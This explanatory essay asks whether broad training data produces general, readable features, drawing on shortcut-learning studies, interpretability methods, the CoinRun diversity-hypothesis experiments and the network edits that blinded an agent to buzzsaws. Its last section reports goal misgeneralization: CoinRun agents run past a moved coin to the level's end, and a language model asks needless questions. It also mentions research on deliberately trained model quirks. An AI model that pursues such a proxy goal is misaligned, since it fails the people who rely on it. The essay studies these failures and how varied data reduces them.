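# Why broad training data and traceable decisions matter for safe and effective AI systems

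## Broad data, general features and traceable decisions

Machine learning builds software from examples. To make a program that distinguishes cows from camels, developers collect labelled pictures and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The resulting program, called a model, follows a rule that nobody wrote. That rule may fail on pictures unlike those in the collection, and when the model gets a picture wrong, developers can't trace the mistake to a faulty line of code.

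One line of argument promises help with both problems at once. It has four links:

1. Broad data lead to general features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, and a general feature stays useful on inputs unlike those in training.
2. General features are easier for people to read.
3. A readable decision lets developers find the cause of an error.
4. Knowing the cause lets them correct it.

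If the whole chain holds, broad data reduces errors and lets developers repair those that remain. But four links that each held independently in four cases out of five would all hold together in only about two out of five (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A developer may also find exactly where a decision went wrong and still be unable to correct it. The following cases therefore test each link separately.

### What the training data reward

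A model's training distribution is the range of situations its training examples come from and how often each situation occurs. Generalization is success on examples outside the training set, which may or may not come from the same distribution. Developers usually shuffle their data and hold back a random part for testing, so the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A good test score therefore doesn't show how well the model would do on examples from a different distribution.

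The cows and camels come from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Suppose a training set has 500 cows, all on grass, and 500 camels, all on sand. The rule "grass means cow" scores 100%, but so does a rule based on the animal's shape, so the data doesn't favour either. With ten times as many pictures from the same pastures and deserts, both rules still score 100%. If 100 cows on sand and 100 camels on grass are added to the original thousand pictures instead, the grass rule scores 1,000 out of 1,200, or 83%, while the shape rule still gets everything right. Because training works by reducing error, it now favours the shape rule.

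A dataset's size is the number of examples in it, and its breadth is how widely they vary in the factors that matter to the task, here the pairing of animal and background. How often each pairing appears also matters. If the same 200 unusual pictures are added to the set of 10,000, the grass rule is still right 98% of the time, and the model gains much less from learning to recognize the animal.

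*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule, such as "grass means cow", that works on test data similar to the training data but fails on data that differ. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task by using shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used location instead, and fell to random guessing once location no longer matched the label. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets alone would solve this problem, because they keep the systematic biases of small ones.

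Real classifiers make the imagined mistake too. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-recognition service a photo of a cow in a pasture, which it labelled correctly with 0.99 confidence, and one of a cow on a beach, for which its top five labels included water and seashore but no cow. They then measured the effect on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals trigger. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations got 19% of new pictures from those locations wrong, and 41% of pictures from nine unfamiliar ones. More pictures per location hardly helped. On pictures cropped to the animal, accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Going from two training locations to ten also made little difference, which weakens the case for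 breadth. Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow only with far more than ten locations.

In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) used 4,565 hours of driving by people who steered small sidewalk robots over the internet at 161 locations. They trained 21 versions of a navigation model on different slices of the data and had each version drive unfamiliar routes in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. When they held the total at 128 hours and spread it over more locations, failures fell by about 15% with each doubling of the number of locations. At that rate, halving the failures takes about twenty times as many locations. Extra hours at the same locations had a negligible effect, and two hours at each seemed to be enough. These results clearly separate the effect of breadth from that of size, though four test sites are few.

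Studies of other kinds of task found similar results. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used simulated warehouse robots, more recorded steps from the same tasks improved performance on those tasks but not on new ones. Adding tasks to the data helped more. In *EgoVerse* (2026), a collection of first-person recordings of people for training robots, adding scenes likewise helped more than adding footage per scene. However, the study measured prediction error on recorded data, which is only indirect evidence of how well a robot would complete a job.

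However, the benefit depends on the kind of variety. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) argues that variety in environments and objects is crucial, while other kinds may matter less or even be confounding. In the cow example, using a thousand different camera models would add variety but leave the grass rule at 100%.

A model may still learn a shortcut even when its training data has the right variety. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the example, cows stand on green in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. A model trained on both sets mixed together may still rely on the background, because it still predicts the animal well. They also give a numerical example with a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an after-effect X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction of Y from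 both puts a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, X₂ gets weights of 0.91 and 0.95. A model trained on the pooled data will therefore rely almost entirely on X₂, and its error has no upper limit once somebody changes X₂ directly. When Y is predicted from X₁ alone, X₁ gets a weight of exactly 1 in both environments.

Their remedy, invariant risk minimization, keeps the environments separate during training. It adds a penalty that grows with how much rescaling the model's output for any one environment could improve its fit there. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that the method works only if the misleading correlation varies between environments and the useful one does not. If photographers in every country take 90% of their cow pictures on grass, the method cannot identify the link between cows and grass as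 misleading.

The training procedure also affects which features a model learns. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour served as a shortcut. The network learned to use colour early in training and relied mainly on the digit itself only later. Smaller batches (fewer examples behind each adjustment) weakened the reliance on colour, and random noise in the pictures strengthened it. Models can therefore learn different features from the same pictures, so broad data make general features more likely but do not guarantee them.

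### Reading and changing features

A neural network turns each input into a series of lists of numbers, called activations. Real lists have thousands of entries, but this example uses a list of three, (2, 1, 0). Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction among these numbers, and that how far the activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. If the direction for grass is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the strength of the grass feature is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0.

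Researchers can find such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one piece of information from the activations. They record activations for pictures with and without grass, then fit the direction that best separates the two groups. They can also use sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate tool, to look for many directions at once without labels.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the decision depends on it. To test for dependence, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Subtracting twice the grass direction from (2, 1, 0) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose grass reading is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The effect on the answer depends on the rest of the network. If the next step computes a cow score with the weights (0.8, −0.6, 0), the score is 1.0 both before and after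 the change, so the model doesn't use grass in the score even though the probe can detect it. With the weights (1, 0, 0), the score drops from 2.0 to 0.8, so grass was supplying more than half of it.

The same arithmetic shows a problem with corrections. The direction (1, 0, 0) might represent a feature the developers want to keep, such as daylight. In that case, removing grass has also cut the daylight reading from 2.0 to 0.8. Because removing one feature also changes features with overlapping directions, developers who know the cause of an error may be unable to remove it without damaging other features.

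The usual reason for expecting general features to be the readable ones is that people's own concepts are general. A feature for hooves that works in every setting matches an existing word, whereas a feature fitted to chance details of a thousand pictures probably matches nothing. This is roughly the diversity hypothesis, which the case of a game-playing agent tests. The link between generality and readability looks like the weakest of the four. Grass is a shortcut but is very easy to read, so readability is poor evidence that a feature is general, whether or not general features tend to be readable.

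### Four kinds of trace

A trace is evidence that links a decision to what produced it: parts of the input, internal features, training data or records of operation. For the first three, researchers use attribution, a calculation that assigns shares of an output to its sources. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these methods use mostly the same techniques. The researcher either alters a source and observes how the output changes, or estimates that change from a gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the source.

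One way to trace a model's decision about an image is to find which parts of the image produced it. The simplest method covers one patch with a grey square and runs the model again, which takes one run per patch. Computing a gradient takes only a pass or two through the network. Covering patches one at a time can mislead, because if either of two patches of grass is enough for the model to answer "cow", covering one of them changes nothing. The Shapley value, from game theory, addresses this by averaging a patch's contribution over every combination of the others. Twenty patches already make 1,048,576 combinations, so practitioners approximate the value. Zhang and colleagues point out that different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

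Researchers study a model's internal features to learn what it computed on the way to its answer. They use probes and steering, or disturb one component and measure the effect on the output. These methods don't require retraining the model, but they do require access to its internals, which customers of a commercial system rarely have, and a lot of skilled labour to find features and work out what they represent.

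**The training data.** The direct way to find which training examples led the model to an answer is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the results. Testing all 1,200 pictures of cows and camels this way requires 1,200 retrainings, and the method is infeasible for a large language model. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining, but with some loss of accuracy.

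**Records of operation.** Logs of inputs, outputs and actions record what a system did, in what order and on whose instructions. They require very little computation, but they take up storage and sometimes reduce privacy. Above all, developers have to plan for them, because a log that wasn't kept can't be recovered later, whereas an occlusion test can still be run next year if the developer has the model. Logs also record only the sequence of events, not the computation inside the model that led from one to the next.

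An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to people, and faithful if it names what caused the decision. It can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the cow classifier comes with a caption that lists horns and an udder as the reasons for its answer. If the answer is still "cow" after the cow is painted out and only the pasture is left, the caption was plausible but wrong. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar case from practice, in which a network may label an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep". The distinction matters most for repairs, because a team that believed the caption might collect more pictures of horns, which would not fix the fault. A language model's written account of its own reasoning needs the same kind of check, since it can be fluent whether or not it is true.

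Traceability also has an older meaning in policy, closer to record-keeping. Under the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented in April 2019, developers should document a system's decisions and the datasets and processes behind them, including how they gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used. These records are meant to allow "identification of the reasons why an AI-decision was erroneous", which could in turn help prevent future mistakes. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, reproduces the passage on traceability in its own guidance.

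That purpose closely matches the last two links of the chain, but the means is documentation. The group treats explainability, the demand that people can understand and trace a decision, as a separate principle, and it grants that more explainability may reduce accuracy. When nobody can explain a model's output, the guidelines list traceability among the measures that may be needed instead. A developer with complete records of the original thousand cows and camels could meet the documentation standard. Counting the backgrounds in those records would show that every cow stood on grass, but the developer would still have to test the model to learn whether it had used the grass.

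## A game-playing agent trained on 100 to 100,000 levels

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used a video game with randomly generated levels to study how breadth, generalization and readability change together. In such a game, researchers can set the variety of the training data by choosing how many different levels to include. Photographs are harder to use for this purpose because nobody can say exactly how varied a million of them are. The researchers then used the features they had found to diagnose the agent's mistakes and edit its network, so their work bears on all four links of the chain.

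### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. An agent is a program that chooses actions. Here it learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it plays many times and training makes the actions that led to a reward more likely. In CoinRun the agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only reward. Buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits lie in between, and touching any of them ends the level.

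A number called the seed completely determines each level, so researchers can generate as many levels as they like and keep some back for testing. The generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. It rearranges the same small set of objects in every level. It always puts the coin at the far right, which let a later agent learn to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin.

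Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so, as in the sidewalk-robot study, only the breadth of experience differed. The agent with the unlimited supply played about two million different levels. If an agent with 100 levels played about as many rounds, it went through each level about 20,000 times. With 100 levels, the deeper of two network designs completed 99.4% of its training levels but only 66.6% of unfamiliar ones. Its completion rate on unfamiliar levels rose to 84.8% with 1,000 training levels, 95.9% with 4,000 and 97.8% with 16,000, close to the 98.3% it reached with the unlimited supply.

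Besides training on more levels, using a deeper network also helped. After training on 500 levels, the deeper network completed 80.3% of unfamiliar levels and the shallower one 70.5%. Cobbe and colleagues got further improvements with the same number of levels by covering random patches of the screen with colour and by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones.

The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, agents completed 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000 and needed 128,000 to reach 99%. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to a collection of 16 games named Procgen, where agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar ones. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity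 in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), training on more levels also improved performance on new ones in four multiplayer games, though scores on the training levels sometimes fell.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports similar results on artificial data. Raising a measure of diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the accuracy of feature selection from 20% to 100%, while using ten times as many examples increased it from 70% to 100%. Because the two gains start from different baselines, they don't clearly show whether diversity or the number of examples matters more, but adding examples helped less once diversity was high.

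The results from these games therefore give the first link of the chain good support, but the unfamiliar levels come from the same generator as the training levels. A shortcut that works in every CoinRun level, such as "the coin is at the far right", won't lower the agent's score on this test, however many levels it trained on.

### From a value estimate to object detectors

Hilton and colleagues trained their own network on CoinRun for about two billion time steps. The network receives one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time, with two small squares in the corner whose shades encode the character's speed, and has no memory of earlier images. It outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each of nine actions, and a value function, which estimates future reward. Because the coin is the only reward, the value is the probability of reaching it, discounted by 0.1% for each time step it takes.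 If the agent were certain to reach the coin in 200 steps, the correct value would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82.

The picture first passes through five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the third, whose activations form a grid with 32 numbers, or channels, at each position. They wanted to know how much each channel at each position contributed to the value, and for this they used an attribution method with the name integrated gradients. It starts with all the layer's activations at zero, raises them together to their actual levels, averages the slope of the value along the way, and multiplies each average by the activation. If *F* computes the value from the activations *a*, the share of activation *aᵢ* is

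*aᵢ* × ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*aᵢ*)(α*a*) dα.

Averaging matters because the slope at the end point alone can mislead. Suppose the value rises by 0.1 as a coin channel goes from 0 to 1 and then levels off, and the channel is at 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so using it alone would give the coin no credit. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.05, and multiplying it by 2 gives 0.1, the coin's full contribution. The shares add up to the difference between the value for this picture and the value with the layer at zero.

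A share for every channel at every position is still far too much to read. Hilton and colleagues condensed the shares with non-negative matrix factorization, which rewrites a large table as combinations of a few recurring patterns. For example, a table with one row per position and one column for each of three channels might have the rows (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The patterns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are enough to rebuild it, because the first row is twice the first pattern, the second row is the same as the first pattern, and the third row is three times the second pattern. The real table came from a few thousand moments of play. The method doesn't accept negative numbers, so the researchers entered positive and negative shares separately.

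Most of the resulting patterns consisted largely of a single channel. To name each pattern, the researchers looked at the patches of the game screen where it was most active. When they used four patterns, these corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent itself or enemies moving right. They gave each pattern a colour and laid the colours over the screen, so that a viewer could step through a round and see which objects raised or lowered the value.

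These names are approximate. The coin feature also responds strongly to something unrelated, the speed square in the top left corner when the character runs right at full speed. The sign of a feature's effect can also mislead. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network can assign 1 point to each, or 3 points to the coin and −1 to the wall, for the same total. In the second case, someone who looked only at the wall would think the agent was treating it as a danger.

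### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features almost only in that third layer, where the network detects objects. The level generator also works at the level of objects, varying their positions but not their appearance or the rules of the game. This match led to the diversity hypothesis, which states that a network tends to develop readable features at a particular level, such as that of objects, if its training data vary enough at that level, and only if they do.

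The argument for the "only if" half is that people can only be expected to read a feature if it is fairly general, and a model that can succeed by memorizing a narrow training set doesn't need to develop general features. The earlier objection about grass applies to the claim that readable features are general. The hypothesis only claims a tendency, so a few readable shortcuts don't refute it. But if shortcuts are often readable, narrow training could produce plenty of readable features, and the "only if" half would be in doubt.

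Hilton and colleagues don't expect the "if" half to hold strictly, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. A generator could draw different clouds in every level, but detecting clouds still wouldn't help the agent play. They do expect it to hold very often in practice, because they think a lack of diversity is usually what limits generalization.

To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two agents for each size. Two researchers then judged eight features of each agent without seeing how many levels it had trained on. They looked at whether a feature consistently marked the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents and, for the ratings, over both raters.

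| Training levels | Unfamiliar levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.75% to 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.25% to 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10% to 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.75% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.75% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70% to 96.25% |

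All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so only their performance on unfamiliar levels distinguished them. The agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized them. Its value estimate rose smoothly as it neared the end of a level, as though the network had stored the number of steps remaining, and the features behind the rise responded to irrelevant background objects.

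The ratings are noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. That single high rating accounts for the apparent dip between 100 and 300 levels, since the other three ratings at 100 levels average about 9%. The overall rise holds despite the disagreement, because the lowest rating at 100,000 levels (70%) is still above the highest at 100. The blinding was also imperfect, because an agent that has memorized its levels has a smooth value curve, and a rater who noticed one could guess that the training set was small. The researchers also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which makes finding a trend more likely. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

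The scoring rule is a further difficulty, because raters marked a feature down if it tied the value to background objects, which have no bearing on success. A feature that reliably picked out one background object would be easy to read but would still score badly. The ratings therefore mix readability with soundness, and some of their rise with broader training probably comes from the rule itself. Scoring separately whether a rater can tell what a feature responds to and whether the agent is right to use it would show how much. If narrow training produced many features that were readable but unsound, breadth would be making features sounder without making them much more readable.

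The experiment also can't show that breadth improves readability through generalization, as the hypothesis supposes, because generalization and readability both rose as levels were added, though not at the same rate. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, completion of unfamiliar levels rose by 11 points and readability didn't improve, while between 10,000 and 30,000 levels, completion rose by little more than 1 point and readability by 17. Someone could test the hypothesis by keeping the training set at 500 levels, improving generalization with Cobbe and colleagues' other methods, such as random actions or patches of colour, and having the features rated again. If readability also rose, generalization would be the likely cause. If it didn't change, breadth would seem to affect readability more directly.

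### Diagnosing failures and editing the network

The fully trained agent failed about one level in 200, and Hilton and colleagues could usually work out why by stepping through the failure. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the character was in the air, and the agent steered too far to the right. By the time the buzzsaw reappeared, a collision was unavoidable. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which also made the character step off a box and onto an enemy. Many failures resulted from the network's lack of memory. The agent chooses its actions from the current picture alone, so it can't allow for a buzzsaw it saw a moment ago.

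They also searched for errors that hadn't caused a failure by looking for moments when play went much better or worse than the value function had predicted. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. Attribution traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, that the network had mistaken for a coin. At another point the value dropped from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

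To check that explanations like "it took this for a coin" were faithful, the researchers edited the network to blind it to one kind of object, then counted the character's deaths by cause. The edit makes the subtraction from the grass example permanent. For buzzsaws, they multiplied the next layer's weights by the matrix *I* − *vv*ᵀ/|*v*|², where *v* is the direction of the buzzsaw feature. This removes the part of the activations that lies along *v* before the next layer can use it. The direction consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit nearly disconnected that channel.

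Over 10,000 levels, blinding the agent to buzzsaws raised the share that ended on a buzzsaw from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from enemies moving left stayed at 0.16%. Blinding it to enemies moving left raised failures from those enemies to 4.69% and left buzzsaw failures at 0.36%. Failures from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can turn around, so an enemy that the agent failed to see moving left could hit the character on its way back. These results are much firmer evidence than the ratings because they rely on counted collisions rather than people's opinions of pictures.

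The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, 32.20% of levels ended with the agent hitting one. The edit produced only about 39% of the extra failures that real blindness would cause ((12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37)). Repeating the procedure raised this share to about half at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface hadn't revealed. A developer who wanted to remove a harmful feature from a model would face the same problem, and would discover it only by comparing the edited model with a case where the object really is absent.

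Both edits also made the agent worse. Hilton and colleagues list as an open question whether editing can improve a model. That might be hard, because some of the failures they diagnosed involve no faulty feature to remove. If the agent dies because it has no memory of a hidden buzzsaw, for example, it needs a different network with some form of memory. The work on this agent supports the third link of the chain fairly well but doesn't test the fourth.

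### Where added variety did not help

The layers before and after the object detectors were much harder to interpret, which fits the hypothesis. CoinRun has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers seemed mostly to store particular arrangements of coloured pixels. The game's rules are few and fixed, and the late layers seemed to hold mixtures of object combinations that the researchers couldn't decipher.

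If a lack of visual variety caused the problem in the early layers, adding variety should have helped. Hilton and colleagues retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics for the objects. They also tried adding noise to the pictures and, briefly, training on pictures designed to fool the network. They checked the effect with feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the picture step by step until a chosen part of the network responds strongly. This method can produce recognizable textures and shapes from networks trained on photographs, but it produced clouds of colour from the CoinRun network. None of the changes made a noticeable difference.

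The researchers attribute this to CoinRun demanding little visual skill. Even with varied graphics, an agent can get by on recognizing small configurations of pixels, so the extra variety did not require the network to learn anything better. They conclude that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires. This is sensible and fits the cow example, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If added variety fails to produce readable features, a defender can say it was the wrong kind, unless someone specified beforehand which kind the task needs.

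The network's design also affected readability, so two networks trained on the same levels can differ a good deal in how easy they are to interpret. Hilton and colleagues had altered a standard design to make it more readable, and the change that seemed to matter most was reducing the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5. With 12, the object detectors were spread over several layers and mixed with less readable features.

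### Later evidence

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the level-count experiment with new raters. Researchers still use the games. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) tests a new network design on Procgen and reports gains in most of the games but not in CoinRun. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies several interpretability methods to five kinds of CoinRun agent, but every agent trained on ten levels, so the paper can't show the effect of broader training data.

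The largest related study uses photographs and avoids the two-rater problem. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units (single channels or neurons) in nine image models. Each participant saw pictures that activate a unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on 400 million pictures did no better overall than models trained on a million. These scores overstate how interpretable all the models are, since accuracy fell sharply when the two new pictures were slightly less extreme in how they activated the unit.

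This counts against the idea that more data automatically makes models more readable, but it is a weaker test of the diversity hypothesis than it looks. The larger collection differed in both size and breadth, and the models that used it also had a different training objective. A million varied photographs may already be diverse enough that adding more would make little difference, as 30,000 levels are in CoinRun. In the two models trained on 400 million pictures, however, later layers were clearly more readable than earlier ones, which hints in the hypothesis's favour. This pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on a million. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large-scale training might make later layers more readable but early ones less so.

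Human ratings are expensive. One estimate puts the cost of covering every unit of one small model at around $25,000. Automatic scoring would make the level-count experiment easy to repeat at scale, but it isn't yet reliable enough. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders and common automatic scores to language models, some of them with random weights. In many settings, the trained and random models received similar scores. A network with random weights has learned nothing from any data, so a score that is as high for it as for a trained network can't be used to test what broad training data contributes.

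Better evidence supports one step in the argument, that narrow training leaves general features unlearned. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained language models on text of high or low diversity, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer. Models first trained on low-diversity text still failed after their last layer was retrained on diverse text, which suggests that the frozen layers lacked the necessary features. Models first trained on high-diversity text recovered even when their last layer was retrained only on narrow text. But performance dropped again when the whole model continued training on narrow text, so early diversity gave no lasting protection.

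The closest thing to a counterexample comes from CoinRun itself. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained two networks to predict the reward from two successive screens, using about a million time steps from 9,925 rounds of play. A step that reaches the coin earns 10 and any other step earns 0. By the usual standard of error on held-out data, both networks had learned the task. Their mean squared errors were 0.046 and 0.038, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average.

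But Filan found no clear features for it. Feature visualization produced noisy pictures for which the network predicted rewards in the hundreds. For screens of random pixels, the average predicted reward was between 7.3 and 70.5. Filan also trained probes to read off the distance between the character and the coin, which is the quantity a person would use. Even on screens where both were visible, the best probe's error was still about half that of always guessing the average distance. When he edited 16 winning screens so that the character jumped up to a coin above it, the average predicted reward fell from 9.7 to 0.15 in one network and 0.3 in the other.

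These networks had varied levels and good test scores but no readable features. Under the "if" half of the hypothesis, this should rarely happen. One could reply again that the levels had the wrong kind of variety, and this time the reply is somewhat convincing. The layouts varied, but the character always met the coin in much the same way at the end of a level, so nothing in the data required a general notion of touching it. Filan also relied partly on feature visualization, which had already failed on Hilton and colleagues' agent. But the case still makes the hypothesis less useful in practice. A developer with a large, varied dataset and a low test error would have expected readable features and had no warning that they were missing.

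Hilton and colleagues also worry that the hard-to-read features of narrow training might persist in a broadly trained model, alongside the readable ones. A developer could then understand most of the model and still miss the part that matters. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. It tests whether interpretability tools can find a narrow quirk that researchers have deliberately trained into a language model. Changing how the training data were generated substantially changed how readable the quirk was, even when the training method and the strength of the behaviour stayed the same. Mixing the quirk's examples into a model's wider post-training, as a real developer might do by accident, may also make the quirk harder to read than adding them afterwards, though results from one tool were an exception. If that result holds up, broad training could make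 a model's general features easier to read while making narrow ones harder to read.

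## An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun's level generator always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent can earn the full reward either by heading for the coin or by running to the end of the level and bumping into it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to find out which rule their agents had learned.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, as many as in the broadest training set in Hilton and colleagues' experiment. In every training level, the coin was next to the wall at the right-hand end. For the test, they put the coin at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

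This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or falls into the lava fails differently, because its skills haven't carried over. "Goal" here describes only behaviour, and the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally. It does require that the model could do the intended task in the new setting after a little extra tuning, since otherwise the problem would be a lack of skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain the idea.

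An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident, so the failure rate means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their trained agents missed the real one less often, so the coin may have had some influence. They show the rates in a graph without stating percentages. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) gives figures from a repeat with the same number of levels and time steps. Over 50,000 test levels, the trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that moved right and sometimes jumped. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards could explain the difference. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Armstrong and colleagues scored the outcomes differently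 from Langosco and colleagues, so these aren't the percentages behind the original graph.

### Why more levels would not have helped

"Get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward on every training level. If an observer starts with even odds on which rule an agent will learn, and updates on how well each rule does, the odds will still be even after 100,000 levels, because each level multiplies them by 1. Pooling levels from several generators wouldn't help if they all put the coin on the right.

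Shah and colleagues' replication tests this almost directly. They drew training levels from a pool of almost 100 million and used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. When the coin was always at the end in training, their agents still ran past it in the test. The agents also earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests they were hitting it by accident.

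When two rules fit the training data equally well, which one an agent learns depends on the network and the training procedure. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour rules that are simpler or that bring rewards more often along the way, but it is hard to predict which rule that will be. They trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent, though. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to score every object, and from the scores they could predict which object it would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining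 pairs. When they trained an agent on one goal and then on another, some of its preference for the first remained. Developers who broaden the data late in training may therefore not fully undo what an agent learned earlier.

The remedy in CoinRun was to vary the coin's position. In Shah and colleagues' replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in the level, on average over ten training runs. The researchers placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, which would put the coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, so about two-thirds of the training levels had it short of the end. This narrow range was enough for the agents to learn a rule that also worked in the left and middle of the level, where no coin had appeared in training.

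Langosco and colleagues needed even less variation. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. With 2% of levels randomized, an agent that runs right and picks up 55% of the moved coins by accident would miss only 0.9% of all the coins in training (2% × 45%), so even a small incentive to learn the better rule can be enough to greatly reduce the problem.

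The agents still learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles from the variety in the other levels. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, since an agent that has only memorized its levels won't be competent in new ones. But only variation that separates the coin from the end of the level can help an agent learn whether the goal is to "get the coin" or "reach the end".

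Language models can have the same problem. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of unknown letters and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fit both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question", and more examples with two unknowns would not have ruled out either rule.

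### How much variation is enough

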